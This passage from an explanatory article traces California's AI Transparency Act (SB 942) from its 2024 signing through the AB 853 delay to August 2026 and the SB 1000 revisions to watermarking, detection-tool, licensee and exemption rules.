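The article also disputed how supporters had presented Kyle's views. At the committee's hearing on 2 July, Tom Kemp, who had helped Becker with the bill, quoted an unnamed critic as saying that recent changes had "fixed the biggest issues". The words came from a LinkedIn comment Kyle had written about the June amendments. Kyle recognised them and edited the comment to add that the bill "still has many, many issues".

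Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, returned to the subject on 4 September, after the Legislature had passed the bill. His article *AI Checkers Forcing Kids To Write Like A Robot* describes how an AI checker in the writing program Grammarly rated his child's school essay as 18% AI-written. When the child replaced the word "devoid" with "without", the score fell to 0%. A later draft scored 17%, and the checker did not indicate which passages were responsible. Masnick argued that bills like SB 942 would lead to more of this guesswork.

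The example shows why students should not have to rely on such checkers, but it is a poor argument against the final bill, which did not cover text. The bill's tools had to recognise a company's own images, video and audio, not judge whether a person's vocabulary sounded artificial. Masnick's worry about misplaced trust applies in another way, because some people will take the absence of a mark as proof that a picture is real.

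### The signature and other AI bills

The Legislature sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he signed it on 19 September. The official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), is Chapter 291 of that year's statutes and adds the Act to the Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.

In the signing announcement from his office, Senator Josh Becker called the Act an example of "sensible AI regulations that protect consumers without stifling innovation". Drew Liebert, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said the Act would give internet users "a fighting chance" to recognise AI-generated fakes. The announcement does not quote Newsom.

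The announcement says that the law "goes into effect on January 1, 2025", but that providers' duties start in 2026. The Act became part of California law on the 2025 date, and the duties start on its operative date, which the Legislature later postponed to August 2026.

SB 942 was one of 17 AI bills that Newsom signed that September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024). Another was AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI models to publish information about their training data. The law firm Cooley considered these two laws potentially the most important for technology companies (*California's new AI laws focus on training data, content transparency*, 2024). Both were due to take effect on 1 January 2026.

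Later that month, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. He objected in part that the bill focused on large models even though small ones could pose similar risks. A similar objection applies to SB 942, because a little-used image generator can make a fake as convincing as a popular one can. But SB 942 measures size by the number of users, which is more clearly connected to its purpose, since popular systems are likely to produce more of the content that people encounter.

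### The March text and the enacted law

| Subject | Text of 20 March 2024 | Law as enacted on 19 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Media covered | Images, video, audio and text, with different duties for each | Images, video and audio |
| Visible label | Compulsory, except on audio alone | Optional for users, but providers must offer it |
| Hidden mark | Compulsory, except in text; separate metadata names the tool, date and time | Compulsory; conveys the provider, system and version, time and date, and a unique identifier where feasible and reasonable |
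| Detection tool | Built by the provider and available on its website and app | May come from another company; provider may limit access for security reasons |
| Licensees | Provider must end access if it has reason to believe a licensee removed a disclosure | Provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee disabled the hidden marks |
| State agency's role | Department of Technology runs a registry and reviews the disclosure rules every two years | None |
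| Who may sue a provider | Attorney General | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel |
| Start date | None stated; 1 January 2025 by default | 1 January 2026 |

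## The start date moves to August 2026 and the law is revised

AB 853, a 2025 law, postponed the start of SB 942's duties from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. About eight weeks after the duties began, another law, SB 1000, rewrote many of them.

### AB 853 and the new start date

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote AB 853 after AB 3211 failed. In July 2025, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as an extension of SB 942 and still expected that law's duties to begin in January 2026. The Senate added the delay to August 2026 in floor amendments on 5 September. The Assembly accepted the amendments a week later by 60 votes to 4, according to LegiScan's *CA AB853* (2025), and the bill became law on 13 October.

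According to the Assembly staff analysis for that final vote, available on CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), the Senate delayed the existing law "to align with the AI EU Act" (the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act). The Senate's floor analysis mentions the delay without explaining it. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), a local news report, later gave a second reason, to allow companies more time to develop the technology. That may well have been a motive, but neither analysis mentions it.

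The European Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. A passage quoted by the Judiciary Committee lists watermarks, metadata and several other methods without requiring any one of them. The marking requirement is close to SB 942's latent disclosure. The European Act goes further on visible labels, because it requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose clearly that the content is artificial, while SB 942 let users choose whether to include a visible label.

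Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50*. A company that sells the same image generator in California and the EU could therefore prepare for both laws at once.

California's law may also have influenced the European rules. Three academics who chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI-generated content said that it played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the marking rules. They made the statement for an announcement by Becker's office, so they may have overstated the law's influence, and they did not identify any rule that came from California.

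### New duties for platforms, hosting sites and camera makers

AB 853 did not change what covered providers had to do. It added three other groups to the Act:

- **Large online platforms, from 1 January 2027.** These are social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users whether there is any, and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly strip it out, as far as this is technically feasible.
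- **Hosting sites, from 1 January 2027.** A website that offers GenAI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that does not add the disclosures SB 942 requires.
- **Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders, from 1 January 2028.** New devices must by default add a hidden mark with the maker's name, the device, and the time and date. Users must have a choice about including it.

These duties cover the two steps that SB 942 left out: labelling real recordings and showing the labels to the public. Assembly staff wrote that SB 942 left viewers to seek out a detection tool, and that AB 853 would shift this burden to the platforms. They also expected the camera rules to be easier to enforce than rules on GenAI, because only a limited number of companies make cameras, while anyone can copy open-source software.

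The hosting rule resembles the one in AB 3211 and has the same strengths and limits, except that a site now breaks the law only if it acts "knowingly".

TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed AB 853. They argued that adding requirements before SB 942 had taken effect was premature, and that the industry was still developing its standards. They pointed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes technical standards for recording where media came from and whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill imposed requirements before the tools to meet them were widely available.

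In July 2025 Wicks agreed to postpone the camera rules by two years, after critics questioned whether every type of recording could carry a mark. The final text also requires camera makers to comply only where doing so is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. The September amendments dropped a proposed ban on software designed mainly to remove hidden marks.

### The first weeks of the law

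The duties enacted in 2024 began on Sunday 2 August 2026, the date set in the statute. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), an announcement from Senator Josh Becker's office, instead gives 1 August. In it, Becker called the law "the beginning of a quiet revolution" and said most people would not notice dramatic changes overnight. Piedmont Exedra reported that at a news conference on Monday 3 August, he compared the hidden data to a "nutrition list" of the ingredients in a piece of content. Meta and Google did not answer the outlet's questions about whether they were complying.

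The announcement also said that people would be able to find out where content came from and, "in many cases, who created it". The second claim is true only if "who" means the company, because the Act at that time prohibited detection tools from showing data that could identify the user.

Early tests suggested that many companies were not ready. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies:

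- the large technology companies Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detection tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all of the company's own test images. Indicator did the work with WITNESS, a digital rights group, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

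The seven companies without tools did not necessarily break the law, because a provider could use another company's tool, and in August the Act still applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. The poor results of the existing tools are in some ways more worrying. Staff had defended the bill in 2024 by arguing that each company would know exactly which mark to look for, which should have made its own output easy to recognise.

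### SB 1000 and its passage

Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026 to revise the Act before its duties began. It was an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. The Legislature missed the August date, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, so providers spent about two months under the 2024 rules. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) told clients that they would need to revisit many of their compliance measures.

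The votes, listed by CalMatters (2026), were even more one-sided than in 2024. The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it 72 to 0 on 25 August, and all 40 senators approved the Assembly's amendments two days later. No organisation registered opposition. TechNet, which had opposed SB 942 for months, supported SB 1000 on condition that it be amended further.

Becker told the committees that the leading methods of recording provenance had developed in ways the 2024 law did not accurately describe. He also wanted providers' marks to use formats that platforms could read. AB 853 only requires platforms to look for data that follows widely adopted specifications, so they could miss a mark in a company's own format.

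The 2024 Act already required latent disclosures to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", so Becker goes too far in saying that SB 942 did not require marks to be consistent with widely adopted standards. SB 1000 made the requirement more precise. Marks must now comply or work with recognised standards, and the Act defines provenance data as information in a format that works with specifications from an established standards body.

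The bill changed considerably between February and August. The table compares the 2024 Act with the text that became law:

| Subject | 2024 Act | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered provider | Maker of a public GenAI system with over 1,000,000 monthly users | Maker of any public GenAI system |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it | No requirement |
| Free tool | "AI detection tool"; may not show personal provenance data | "Disclosure verification tool"; may show personal information with that person's consent |
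| Content that needs a hidden mark | Created by the system | Created or altered by the system, except for minor modifications |
| Facts in the hidden mark | Provider, system and version, time and date, and identifier, where feasible and reasonable | The same facts, plus whether the system created or altered the content, where technically feasible |
| Licensee disables the marks | Provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours | Provider must end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours |
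| Entertainment exemption | Exclusively non-user-generated games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences | Exclusively non-user-generated video games |

### The end of the million-user threshold

Becker justified removing the threshold by arguing that following current provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model. Senate staff gave another reason, that the duties should also apply to people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker's argument does not fit this group well, because someone who adapts a free model has not paid to develop one.

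The change brings little-used image generators under the law and removes the need to count the users of downloadable models. But the penalty is still $5,000 a day for everyone, so a hobbyist who publishes an image generator without a verification tool could owe $150,000 after 30 days, the same as Google. Alan Kyle's 2024 complaint that the bill would burden start-ups was weak when the law covered only very popular systems, but it is stronger now.

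The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) warned that covering more providers might lead to more court cases, at an unknown cost.

### The visible label

SB 1000 deleted the duty to offer a visible label, although providers may still offer one. Becker argued that such labels create a "binary signal", in which people assume that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect. Senate staff added that visible labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB LLC, which supported the bill, wrote that some people reportedly label real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere.

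The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which had sponsored AB 853, supported SB 1000 in other respects but objected to this change. It argued that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from, and that in most cases their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people. It also noted that Washington State had just adopted a law modelled on California's, including the visible label.

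CITED has the stronger argument. A criminal can type "AI-generated" on a picture without a provider's help, so removing the option does not prevent the abuse that ForensicVB described. Hidden marks also have the problem of a binary signal, especially from 2027, when platforms must tell users whether a file contains provenance data. The practical loss may be small, though, because the label was already optional for users.

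### The verification tool

The tool's new name is more accurate because the tool reads a mark already in the file and does not judge whether a picture looks artificial. The law now expressly allows providers to send users to another company's tool, as long as it can read the providers' marks and people can easily find it through the GenAI system. The second condition partly restores the predictable location that the Assembly removed in August 2024.

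The 2024 rule against showing personal data now has an exception for people who agree to have theirs shown. Senate staff said some users might want credit for their work. The provider must first warn users that they cannot withdraw the information from copies already in circulation.

SB 1000 also tightened most of the privacy rules. A provider may not collect, keep or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act. TechNet argued that this would prevent companies from using the limited operational data they need to maintain the tools. But SB 1000 deleted the separate ban on keeping uploaded files longer than necessary, so a provider may now keep a file that contains no personal information.

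Another new rule prohibits a provider from making access to its GenAI system conditional on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. This may have wider effects than legislators intended. Read literally, it could stop a company from requiring an email address or payment details before someone uses its image generator, because the Act requires neither.

### The hidden mark

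SB 1000 extended the hidden mark to altered content, which the 2024 Act had left out. The mark must now also show whether the system created the content or altered it.

The new duty does not apply to "minor modifications", which the Act lists as changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting a file's format, and removing noise. Senate staff said this was meant to keep small AI edits from triggering the law. The European Act has a similar exception for standard editing. A mark of alteration should therefore now indicate more than a change in brightness, although it still does not show which part of the picture changed. The exception for cropping is more doubtful, since cutting someone out of a photograph can change its meaning. CITED asked for more precise descriptions of the listed techniques.

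SB 1000 made the duty stricter by removing "reasonable" from the feasibility wording, so a provider can no longer leave out a fact merely because including it would be expensive. It also made the duty looser, because technical feasibility now limits the whole duty, including whether the mark must be present. Under the 2024 text, feasibility limited only which facts the mark had to contain and how permanent it had to be.

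### Assistive technology

In June 2026, Disability Rights California raised a new issue in a letter to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The group explained that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may use AI-generated voices in place of natural speech. Marking that speech as AI-generated would misrepresent a person's own words and might reveal their disability. The group asked for an exemption for audio tools.

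Becker feared that people would use a full exemption to avoid the law, and at first proposed only that the mark indicate whether a system was designed mainly as assistive technology. The final text exempts such systems until 1 January 2029, after which their marks must include that statement. The delay gives companies time to adapt, but the statement could reveal a speaker's disability, one of the group's original concerns.

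A provider that falsely describes a system as assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. That penalty expires on 1 January 2029. The ban on false descriptions continues after that, but it appears to carry no fine, because the Act's ordinary $5,000 penalty does not apply to it.

### Licensees

SB 1000 gave providers an alternative to revoking the licence of someone who disables the marks. Assembly staff described the new procedure as "notice-and-cure" and said that it takes account of common digital licensing practices. It works as follows:

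1. The provider tells every licensee about its duties when it grants the licence.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must tell the provider which it did.
4. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

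A non-compliant system could therefore keep running for up to seven days after the provider discovers the problem, up from four under the old rule, but a business that made an honest mistake can correct it without losing its product. The Act now also states that providers do not have to monitor their licensees.

TechNet had complained that the June version made developers police their customers, and it wanted licensees to have direct duties. The final text moved in that direction. It also deleted the rule that limited government lawyers to seeking a court order and legal fees from a licensee, so a licensee that ignores a notice now appears to face the general penalty of $5,000 per violation. TechNet did not get the exemption it wanted for systems supplied to businesses.

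### The entertainment exemption

Assembly staff wrote in June 2026 that the 2024 exemption responded to concerns from the video game industry, although their 2024 analyses had not mentioned those concerns. The March version of SB 1000 exempted only games that could not produce highly realistic images. In June, after negotiations with the industry and the Privacy Committee, Becker restored the 2024 wording. The amendments of 21 August then removed television, streaming, films and interactive experiences from the exemption, leaving only video games.

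The August analyses do not explain this last change. CITED had earlier praised the bill for removing vague terms such as "interactive experiences", which the Act never defined. This may have been one reason for the change. Limiting the exemption to games also matches the concern that led to the exemption.

### Lawsuits under the earlier rules

SB 1000 also prevents lawsuits filed before 30 September 2026 from continuing if the conduct at issue is legal under the revised Act. For example, a city attorney who had sued a company in August for failing to offer a visible label would have to drop that claim, but could continue a claim over a missing detection tool, because providers must still make one available.
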